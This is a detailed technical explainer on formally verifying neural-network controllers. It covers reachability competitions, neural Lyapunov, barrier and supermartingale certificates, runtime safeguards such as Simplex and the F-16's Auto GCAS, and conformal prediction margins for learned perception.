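The car-following task resembles the braking car example. Both cars travel at 30 to 32 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the one in front suddenly slows down. The car behind must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. The proofs cover every starting state in these ranges, but only one way for the car ahead to brake.

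For the quadcopter, CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach completed its proof only after shrinking each of the six uncertain starting ranges to a hundredth of its width. In the docking task, simulated flights stayed stable, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, in which the distance-dependent speed limit contains a square root. Nobody has solved the docking benchmark yet.

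In another task, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. It acts 50 times a second and the specification covers ten seconds, so the analysis needs 500 rounds. CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting region.

The two robot rows in the table compare networks of the same size. Engineers trained one on individual states, as is usual, and the other on sets of neighbouring states, which teaches it to react steadily across each set. CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster. Choosing a controller that is easy to verify can therefore help more than improving the verifier.

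A result can also depend on how the model represents the computer's timing. Three of four tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into its safe range by a deadline, assuming that the controller updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and in that model the same controller misses the deadline. A proof for one control frequency may not hold for another, so engineers who change the frequency have to verify the system again.

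The 2026 competition reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues found almost no change in which cases were proved, refuted or undecided. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 and on a rotating actuator from 232 seconds to 66.

### Larger networks, one decision at a time

Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they only have to analyse a single output. VNN-COMP, the competition that includes the ACAS Xu networks, tests this. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks, and in 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. In the main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks were:

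| Network's task | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid operation | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image recognition, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

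The power-grid networks predict how much electricity each generator should produce. The tool checks whether, for every demand near a known one, the predictions come close enough to satisfying limits such as transmission line capacity. It settled all but one case.

Most of the image queries concern robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Checking robustness does not require a formula for a pedestrian, which nobody can write, because it compares the network's answer on an altered image with the correct answer for one known photograph. The result covers only images very close to that photograph, and a car will meet many scenes that resemble none of the photographs.

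The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the biggest of the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries and left 77 of the 200 transformer queries open. The VGG-16 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and a small change leaves the inputs to most ReLUs with a fixed sign. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, also multiply values by one another, which is harder to enclose between straight lines. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible.

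For the traffic-sign networks, the verifier found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries and produced no proofs. These networks are unusual because they round their weights to plus or minus one so that they can run on small computers.

Training for verifiability also works for image networks, but it reduces accuracy. One group of networks in the competition sorts small pictures into ten categories and is trained to resist pixel changes of up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The more accurate of the two versions is right about 58% of the time, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 35% of the test pictures. With changes of up to 2 steps, a similar network is right 84% of the time, and robustness was proved for 66% of the pictures. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, the tool ran out of time on up to 14% of cases for some of these networks.

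### Trusting the verifier

When Coq accepts a proof, a small kernel has checked every step. Neural network verifiers usually produce no proof that can be checked this way, so their users have to trust the verifier itself, a large program that runs on a graphics processor and rounds its numbers.

In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 10 for ACT and one for α,β-CROWN. They can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false "proved" result only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark's designer planted one.

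This casts doubt on ACT's reported proofs for all 200 of the small-transformer queries. No other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal false proofs. ACT's result may well be correct, but a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have had the same score in the competition.

Rounding causes a further problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers. An input very close to the limit can therefore pass in one and fail in the other. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for such borderline counterexamples, but they acknowledge that the difficulty remains. In the long term, they want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

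Researchers now also use AI to write verifiers. Two of them built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. It answered 3,108 queries in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. This is good evidence of quality, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct.

### How far this is from today's robots

In the closed-loop competition's 2026 benchmarks, no controller had more than a thousand nodes, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The largest, for the docking spacecraft, has roughly 68,000 weights, about 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16, and its benchmark is still unsolved. In the single-decision competition, verifiers can handle networks with millions of weights, but usually only for inputs close to a known one.

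Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers build them on large language models with billions of weights. A single image at VGG-16's input size contains 150,528 numbers, more than 12,000 times as many inputs as the largest closed-loop benchmark allows. Akinwande and colleagues avoided this problem by training an image generator for an otherwise empty road with one obstacle, but nobody has a comparable generator for a factory floor with people in it.

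Larger computers alone are unlikely to close the gap, because the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU whose input could have either sign, and the reachable set widens with each round. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that applying formal verification directly to foundation models is severely difficult, both because of their scale and because of the problem of specifying what to prove. They recommend proving properties of the smaller components around the model and leaving the model outside the trusted core. Some researchers avoid the round-by-round calculation by using a function that covers all future moments together, and others put an unverified network inside a verified safeguard.

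## Certificates that cover every future at once

A verifier that computes reachable sets must track the plant round by round, and its small overestimates add up. Engineers can avoid this round-by-round calculation by finding a function that assigns a number to every state and proving that the number always changes in the required direction.

The function V(x) = x², the square of the distance from the centre, works for the lane-keeping car. A car at x is at x/2 one second later, so V drops to a quarter of its value. This is true at every position, so the same one-step calculation applies again each second and shows that V keeps dropping for as long as the car drives.

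### Settling down and staying out

Lyapunov functions, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, prove that a system settles. Such a function, V, must be zero at the resting point, positive at every other state, and must fall along every motion of the system (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*). The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves like this, falling until the pendulum hangs still.

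A barrier function B proves that a system never enters a forbidden region. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires B to be positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and falling as the system moves wherever B equals zero. To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to pass through a state where B is zero, but B is falling there and so can't become positive.

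The braking car has a barrier function that one can check by hand. Once the brakes have taken hold, let

B = v²/10 − d,

which is the distance the car still needs at 5 metres per second squared, minus the distance it has. When the half-second delay ends, a car at 20 metres per second has at least 40 metres left, so B is at most zero. If the car has passed the obstacle, d is negative and B is positive. While the car brakes with deceleration a, the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed at the rate a, so B changes at the rate

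v − va/5 = v(1 − a/5).

This is zero or negative whenever a is at least 5, so B never rises and the car never passes the obstacle. The calculation also covers brakes whose strength varies from moment to moment, as long as it never drops below 5. On the wet road, where a is 4, B rises at the rate 0.2v and the certificate fails.

Here B never rises at any state, which is enough. If engineers check only the border, where B is zero, then B has to fall there, because not rising is too weak a condition. Suppose a system moves to the right at constant speed, every x above zero is unsafe, and B = x³. The rate of change of B is proportional to x², which is zero at the border, so B is not rising there, yet the system still crosses into the unsafe region.

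Programmers have long reasoned this way. Every operation of seL4 preserves the kernel's invariants, so they stay true however long the kernel runs. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares Lyapunov functions with ranking functions, which prove that a program eventually stops. A ranking function drops at every step and has a lowest value, so the program cannot run forever.

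### When chance is involved

Gusts and sensor noise can briefly raise the value of any useful function, so a certificate for a random system has to be based on averages. A supermartingale is a quantity whose average after the next step is no higher than its current value.

Suppose that each step multiplies a quantity x by 1.2 or by 0.7, with equal chance. It could be the size of a swaying motion that gusts enlarge and a controller damps. It starts at 1, and 10 is unsafe. Take V(x) = x. From any x, the average after one step is

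(1.2x + 0.7x) / 2 = 0.95x,

so V falls on average, and the chance that x ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10.

To see why, suppose we run 1,000 copies of the process and freeze each copy when it reaches 10. The average starts at 1 and tends to fall. If more than 100 copies typically reached 10, those copies alone would add up to more than 1,000, which would put the average above 1, since no copy can be negative. The argument sets no time limit, so it covers every future step. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses the general form of this rule, in which the chance that V ever reaches a level β is at most its starting value divided by β.

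The function V(x) = x² gives a better limit. One step multiplies the average of V by (1.44 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.965, so V still falls on average. V starts at 1 and is 100 when x reaches 10, so the chance of reaching 10 is at most 1%. The average of x³ rises by 3.55% a step, so x³ is not a certificate. The largest power that works is about 2.58, which gives a limit of 0.26%. The true chance lies between 0.16% and 0.26%, so the first certificate was correct, but its limit was at least about 40 times too high. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) finds that a trained neural network can also follow the true probability more closely than a linear function, and that adding nodes tightens the limit.

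Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, tighten the limit in a different way, by counting the minimum number of steps it takes to reach disaster. In the example, x needs at least 13 rises in a row to get from 1 to 10, and V(x) = x falls by 5% on average at every step. The 10% limit is therefore multiplied by 0.95¹³, which lowers it to about 5.1%.

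A system may also have to reach a goal. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require the average of V to fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system arrives. V cannot fall below zero, so the system must eventually reach either the goal or the unsafe region. If V starts at 1 or less and is at least λ wherever the system is unsafe, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. This was the first method to give such a guarantee over unlimited time for a broad class of nonlinear random systems.

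All of these limits depend on the two multipliers. If the gusts multiply x by 1.4 instead of 1.2, the average next value is 1.05x, which is greater than x, so V(x) = x is no longer a certificate. The chance of ever reaching 10 is then between 64% and 68%, although the typical path still drifts slowly downwards.

### Learning the function

People can find such functions for simple systems, often by thinking about energy. There is no general method for most nonlinear systems, so researchers train neural networks as candidates. Abate and colleagues use a learner and a verifier in a loop. The learner adjusts the network until it meets the conditions at a set of sample states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state where the network violates a condition. If it finds one, it adds the state to the samples and the learner runs again. If it proves that no such state exists, the network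 is a certificate.

The main example has two quantities, x and y. While y decays at the rate −y, x changes at the rate x(y − 1), so it grows as long as y is above 1. The task is to find a function that falls as the system moves, everywhere in a circle of radius 100 around the resting point x = y = 0. One can follow the loop by hand with functions of the form V = x² + cy², which fall wherever x²(y − 1) is less than cy².

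1. Try c = 1. At x = 10 and y = 10 the left side is 900 and the right side is 100, so this state is a counterexample.
2. Try c = 100. The first counterexample is no longer a problem, since 900 is less than 10,000. But at x = 50 and y = 2 the left side is 2,500 and the right side is 400.
3. Try c = 2,500. For every y, y − 1 is at most y²/4, and inside the circle x² is below 10,000 unless y is zero. The left side is therefore always below 2,500y². When y is zero, the left side is −x², which is negative. No counterexample exists.

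Abate and colleagues' network had two nodes, each squaring a weighted sum of x and y. It also succeeded in the third round, after two counterexamples, and took less than four seconds. For each counterexample, the verifier adds 20 random points nearby. Otherwise the learner tends to correct one point at a time, and the next counterexample lies just beside it. The loop is not guaranteed to finish. A larger network, with layers of 5 and 2 nodes, ran out of time on the same circle. Of two systems with three quantities, one took 0.3 seconds and the other took 33 seconds, nearly all of it spent on checking.

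A function V that falls throughout the circle does not prove that every motion starting in the circle stays there. From x = 10 and y = 10, x climbs above 8,000 before it shrinks, far outside the region that the verifier checked. The proof covers only starting states from which V would have to rise for the system to leave the circle. For c = 2,500, these form a thin ellipse that reaches 100 in the x direction but only 2 in the y direction. For tasks about where a system settles, *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires that all starting states lie below some level of V and that every state below that level lie inside the checked region.

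For random systems, proving a success probability of 99.9999% requires V to rise from at most 1 at the start to a million at the edge of the unsafe region. Verifiers that test a grid of points use a limit on the steepness of V to cover the gaps between the points, so a steep V needs a very fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only to about 14. With this change and a better way of calculating steepness, they consistently verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

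Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate checking stage. During training, they calculate bounds on the network over whole regions of states, using set-based methods like those that verify a controller's output. The training error is zero only if the conditions hold in every region, so reaching zero error proves that they do.

### How far the loop reaches

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained a controller and its certificate together for four noisy systems, including a pendulum with two state variables and the chaotic Lorenz system with three. In every case the certificate proved at least a 95% chance of reaching the goal safely. Every simulated run succeeded, which suggests that the proved figure is cautious, as it was for the multiplied quantity.

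The neural network verification competition also has a benchmark of learned safety certificates. Ladner and colleagues list nine control tasks, with two to six state variables each. The systems are this small because a certificate, unlike a robustness query, has to meet its conditions at every state in the region.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, reach far larger systems by restricting which ones they consider. They compared their method with a counterexample-guided loop on a population model of increasing size:

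| State variables | Counterexample-guided loop | Alavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.5 s | 5.2 s |
| 3 | no certificate in 12 hours | 6.2 s |
| 10 | no certificate in 12 hours | 5.9 s |
| 100 | no certificate in 12 hours | 10.1 s |

They also certified a model of motorway traffic with 1,000 state variables in about nine minutes and a network of 13,659 oscillators, laid out like a power-grid test case, in 13 minutes.

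These systems are monotone, so a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later. In the traffic model, adding cars to one stretch of road never leaves fewer cars anywhere afterwards. The fullest road with the heaviest inflow is therefore the worst case, and a checker can ignore the rest. Alavi and colleagues divide the states into boxes and examine only the two corners of each box where all the variables are largest or smallest. The method also requires unsafe states to be those where some quantity is too high, such as a density above 40 on a stretch of road. A condition on one step was not enough for the traffic model, so its certificate uses one that spans 50,000 steps.

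The result is therefore evidence about monotone structure more than size, and many controlled machines are not monotone. For example, a car that brakes harder the closer it gets to an obstacle is not monotone, because being closer now makes it slower later. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the systems they tested were already monotone. They assume monotonicity based on knowledge of the physics and calculate the next state with a simulator, so the certificates hold only for the simulated system.

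Researchers have recently begun using language models to search for certificates. In LLM2Cert, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where the task needs one, a controller. SMT solvers, programs that check whether a set of formulas has a solution, then look for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. If the solvers cannot determine whether such a state exists, a second language-model agent tries to write a proof in Lean. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the first model, which has up to five attempts.

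Cao and colleagues tested this on 105 systems, 25 of them with five or more state variables. LLM2Cert verified 81, 63 of them without feedback. On the 51 systems that existing tools could handle, it verified 40, while those tools together verified 19. Only 11 of the 19 certificates passed when the conditions were applied strictly. Some tools had left out a small region around the resting point, where the function and its rate of change are both too close to zero to distinguish from rounding error. Others had accepted a condition that held only within a numerical tolerance. Existing tools did find certificates for two systems that LLM2Cert left unverified, so it does not replace them.

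### Goals, sequences and networks

Many requirements are more complex than "avoid this region". A chip design may have to answer every request eventually, however many others arrive in the meantime. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, prove such rules with a neural ranking function. A tool turns the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the chip violates the rule. A run breaks the rule only if the automaton passes through certain marked states infinitely often. The ranking function must drop each time the automaton reaches a marked state and must never rise in between. It cannot drop for ever, so no run breaks the rule.

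Giacobbe and colleagues trained the function on random runs of the chip, rounded its weights so that a solver could treat them as whole numbers, and had the solver check every possible step. On 194 standard tasks, with any time limit below five hours, the method solved on average 11% more than the leading commercial tool, and 34% and 60% more than two academic ones. A chip has finitely many states, so verifying one is more like verifying software than verifying a car. For random physical systems, Abate lists supermartingale conditions for reaching a goal, for returning to it again and again, for staying there, and for combinations of these. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme in the UK has funded a project by Giacobbe on this subject.

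Long tasks can be easier to verify in pieces. Žikelić and colleagues (2023) tested a point-like robot that had to cross nine rooms without hitting the walls, despite random disturbances. When they trained one controller for the whole journey, the robot sometimes hit a wall and the method gave no guarantee. They then divided the journey into moves between rooms and allowed up to four hours of computation for each move. Three of the verified moves led from the start to the goal, with proved success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of about 33% for the whole journey. None of the plotted runs reached a wall, so loose bounds probably account for most of the remaining 67%. Twenty moves at 75% each would give a guarantee of only 0.3%, so long chains need very tight bounds for each move.

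Large machines also consist of parts that run at the same time. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, computing one certificate for an entire power grid is intractable, so researchers build certificates for the parts and combine them. They have to limit how strongly the parts affect one another. Suppose a and b are the errors of two connected generators, each of which would halve its error every second if it ran alone, and the connection adds 0.3 times the neighbour's error:

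a → 0.5a + 0.3b and b → 0.5b + 0.3a.

V is the larger of the two generators' errors. Each second, a generator keeps half of its own error and gains 0.3 times its neighbour's, so neither error can exceed 0.5V + 0.3V = 0.8V. V therefore falls by at least 20% a second, and the pair settles. If the connection adds 0.6 times the neighbour's error instead, the limit becomes 1.1V and the certificate no longer proves that the pair settles. When the two errors are equal, both then grow by 10% a second, although each generator is stable by itself.

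Engineers call a limit of this kind a small-gain condition. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) uses one to combine the barrier functions of a network's parts into one for the whole network. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) trains a neural barrier function for each part and uses monotonicity to keep the checks small. The field is young, and in January 2026 *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* identified no earlier neural controllers for large connected systems with certificates of cooperative safety and stability.

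### Searching and checking, compared with software

Neural certificates combine an unverified search with a trusted check, as Leroy's compiler does. Nobody has to trust the training of the network or the language model that proposed a formula, because a bad candidate fails the check.

For a physical system, however, the check has to cover a continuous range of states. A single counterexample is enough to refute a candidate certificate, as *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes, but accepting one requires a proof about infinitely many states. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the computation required for branch and bound grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can become prohibitive.

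To measure how much the difficulty of checking varies, Cao and colleagues gave the solvers the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert had found. For the 41 systems built from polynomials, the solvers confirmed all the certificates, in under two seconds on average. For the 40 others, which contain functions such as cosines, they confirmed only 18, even with 15 minutes for each condition. Lean alone confirmed 34 of these 40, but took more than ten minutes on average.

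Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that their conditions imply safety or stability, and Lean's kernel checked those proofs. But Lean checked only 43 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 certificates. For the other 253, the reader also has to trust the solvers, which are much larger programs than Lean's kernel.

The remaining difference is that a certificate, unlike a proof about `must_brake`, depends on equations of motion that somebody wrote or fitted. A wrong number in those equations can invalidate the certificate, as the change from 1.2 to 1.4 did. For unknown systems, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) fits a model to recorded data, then uses that model to train and verify a controller and a Lyapunov function. Earlier work that it builds on also limits the model's error and requires the certificate to hold for every system within that limit.

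Such a margin weakens the guarantee in the example of the multiplied quantity. Suppose measurements establish only that the upward factor never exceeds 1.3. V(x) = x still works, because its average never rises, and the chance of reaching 10 is still at most 10%. V(x) = x² fails for any factor above about 1.23, so the engineers can no longer use it to prove the 1% limit.

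## Learned perception and safeguards during operation

No verifier can yet analyse a controller with billions of weights. Engineers can leave such a network unproved as the main controller and surround it with small parts that they can prove correct. A program called a runtime monitor checks each action before it reaches the brakes or motors. If an action would bring the system too close to a limit, a simple backup controller that engineers have analysed in advance takes over. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme calls its version of this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

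*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, and the main controller can even be a person. The function `must_brake` could serve as this kind of monitor because it is small enough to verify as ordinary software.

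### One control cycle

Suppose a neural network drives the braking car at 20 metres per second towards the stationary obstacle. Each control cycle lasts a tenth of a second. One of them might go as follows:

1. The sensors measure a distance of 52.5 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second.
2. The network proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.
3. The monitor uses the world model to calculate the result. At the next cycle the car would be 50.49 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20.2 metres per second.
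4. The monitor calculates whether the backup controller could still stop the car from there. It would need 50.9 metres, so the monitor rejects the proposal.
5. The backup controller brakes now, while the car has 52.5 metres and needs 50.

If the network had proposed holding the car's speed, the monitor would have accepted, because the car would have had 50.5 metres left at the next cycle and needed 50. Holding speed again then would have left only 48.5 metres, so the backup controller would have had to brake.

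The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. Waiting until the car breaks the safety rule would be too late, because at 45 metres the car has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The proof works like the invariant proofs for seL4. It assumes that the backup can stop the car at the start. In each cycle, either the monitor accepts an action after checking that the backup could still stop the car one cycle later, or the backup acts from a state where it can stop the car. The backup can therefore always stop the car, whatever the network outputs. The proof also assumes that the sensors and brakes work, that the monitor finishes its calculation in time, and that the world model predicts the next cycle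 correctly.

For the car, a formula gives the stopping distance. For more complicated machines, engineers often cannot calculate in advance all the states from which the backup would succeed. The monitor can then simulate the backup's manoeuvre in every cycle. It accepts an action only if the simulated manoeuvre stays safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or flying in a circle for a fixed-wing aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

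Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking each manoeuvre in operation also removes the need to prove the backup controller correct in advance. Any program, including another neural network, can propose an escape plan, and if a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

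### Switching, blocking and adjusting

The oldest form of the arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It gives the backup controller full control as soon as the monitor rejects an action. In the cycle above, the car would brake at full strength. Such interventions are abrupt, and control can switch rapidly back and forth near the limit. Designers can prevent the rapid switching by keeping the backup in charge until a condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

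A shield blocks unsafe actions and lets the main controller choose among the rest. With 52.5 metres left, a shield would reject the acceleration but allow the network to hold its speed for one more cycle. Shields suit controllers that choose from a short list of actions. Researchers have also used them during trial-and-error training, so that the network never carries out an action that violates the specification. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using a shield to block single bad actions and switching to the backup when the assumptions behind the network's use no longer hold.

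A barrier-function filter changes the proposed action as little as possible. It needs a barrier function like those in the previous section, usually with the sign reversed, so that a positive value h means the system is safe. Among all the actions the machine can carry out, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal that satisfies

ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero.

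For the braking car, leaving out the brakes' delay, the margin is h = d − v²/10. If the car brakes with deceleration b, the margin changes at the rate −v + vb/5. At 20 metres per second and with α set to 2, the condition becomes

b ≥ 5 − h/2.

The filter does not intervene when the margin is 10 metres or more. At 8 metres it requires a deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared, at 4 metres at least 3, and at zero the full 5. The car therefore slows gradually instead of making an emergency stop at the last moment. If the network already brakes hard enough, the filter changes nothing.

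This works only if some available action always satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking always does. For a robot with many obstacles around it, engineers may not be able to prove that such an action always exists, so some filters include a slack variable, which lets the calculation violate the condition at a penalty. The filter can then always find an action, but that action may be unsafe. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, uses a filter with slack. With the filter, a real robot arm went around a bottle that it knocked over without the filter.

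### A safeguard on fighter jets

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

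Auto GCAS is a Simplex-style safeguard in which the main controller is the pilot. The monitor predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a stored terrain map, plus a safety margin. If the path would meet the ground, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In flight tests before its introduction, the system completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if all of them succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than about once in 530 recoveries.

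Experience in service is stronger evidence. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014 and is installed on more than 600 F-16s. The company helped build the system, but each save was an actual dive that the system ended. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), another of its developers, states in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 fatalities and the system can prevent 98% of them.

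A person flies the F-16, so these figures are not evidence about neural controllers. The logic of the safeguard is the same for both, but a network might push the aircraft to its limits far more often than trained pilots do, which would give the monitor many more chances to fail.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot thought they probably would after a single needless "fly-up". In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on their choices, the designers decided that a recovery is free of nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed.

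Auto GCAS also must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to its direction of travel, or when a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on has failed. In some of these states the recovery itself would be dangerous. A proof of a safeguard therefore has to list the states in which the safeguard offers no protection.

### What the monitor can see

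According to AFRL, Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database. The ground stays where the map shows it, so the monitor does not have to recognise anything. A car's monitor has to find pedestrians, vans and fallen branches with sensors. If it gets its list of obstacles from the same neural network that drives the car, it will miss whatever the network misses. Zheng and colleagues explain that if a pedestrian is missing from the car's description of the scene, the later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that does not match the road.

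The monitor can have its own, simpler way of seeing. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The detector groups the laser measurements by their geometry, without a neural network, and researchers have derived when it is certain to detect an obstacle. An obstacle at distance x must have a height y of at least

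y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the detector's settings.

Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The monitor is then certain to detect an obstacle 70 centimetres high within 30 metres. A car with a brake delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from 15 metres per second (54 km/h), ignoring the time between scans. Below that speed, the car is sure to stop for any stationary obstacle at least 70 centimetres high, even if the driving network misses it. To cover lower obstacles, the car has to drive more slowly.

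The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. It covers whether an obstacle exists but not what it is, so the monitor cannot distinguish a child about to step into the road from a post. Bansal and colleagues tested their design in simulated driving without other traffic, using obstacles they hid from the network.

### A margin from past errors

Many tasks need a neural network for perception because no simple detector can find the relevant objects. Engineers can measure the network's errors and add a margin. Conformal prediction is a method for calculating a margin that comes with a guarantee.

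Suppose a car uses a network to estimate the distance to an obstacle from camera images. Overestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make the car brake too late. Engineers drive towards obstacles at known distances on 99 separate occasions, take one image from each and record by how much the estimate exceeds the true distance. For a target of 95%, they take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. In general, they take the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, n is the number of measured errors and α is the accepted risk. Here k is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

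Suppose the 95th smallest error is 3 metres and the car needs 50 metres to stop. An estimate of 53 metres may mean that only 50 remain, so the monitor has to trigger braking at 53 metres. The car also covers 2 metres between readings, which raises the threshold to 55 metres, compared with 52 without the allowance for error.

The guarantee follows from counting, as it did for the weakest of several brake tests. If the error on the next image arises in the same way as the 99 measured errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the first 95 places, and so of being no larger than the 95th smallest measured error. This holds for any network. If the network is poor, the method still gives a valid margin, but it might be 30 metres instead of 3.

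The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the engineers might have collected. For about 1 in 20 of these sets, the resulting margin covers less than 91% of new images. The 95% is also an average over all kinds of image. If 4% of the images show people in dark clothing and the network badly misjudges every one of them, the margin can still reach its 95% target if it fails on no more than 1% of the other images.

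Conformal prediction needs more data as the permitted failure rate falls. A margin that fails on at most one image in a billion requires at least 999,999,999 error measurements, so the method, like test driving, becomes impractical for guaranteeing very low failure rates.

### Twenty images and a dark road

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 20 during the car's two-second approach to the obstacle. A safety proof for the whole approach needs the margin to hold in every image. The simplest way to bound the chance of at least one failure is to add the risks for each image. Twenty risks of 5% add up to 100%, so this method gives no guarantee that the margin holds in all 20 images.

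The true probability that the margin holds in all 20 images depends on how the errors are correlated. It is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if the errors are independent, and 95% if the images always fail together. A guarantee for single images does not determine which case applies.

The braking car can recover from a single bad image because the next one comes a tenth of a second later. But errors tend to come in runs, since a reflection that hides the obstacle in one image probably hides it in the next. A run of overestimated distances can make the car brake too late.

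One remedy is to accept a risk of only 0.25% per image, as Nath and colleagues did for each of their robot's 20 steps. This requires at least 399 measured errors, and with exactly 399 the margin is the largest of them. Engineers can instead treat a whole approach as one case. They record the worst error among the 20 images in each of 99 approaches and use the 95th smallest of these 99 errors as the margin. On the next approach, this margin holds in all 20 images with probability 95%, regardless of how the errors within an approach depend on each other. It will be at least as large as the margin for single images and may be much larger.

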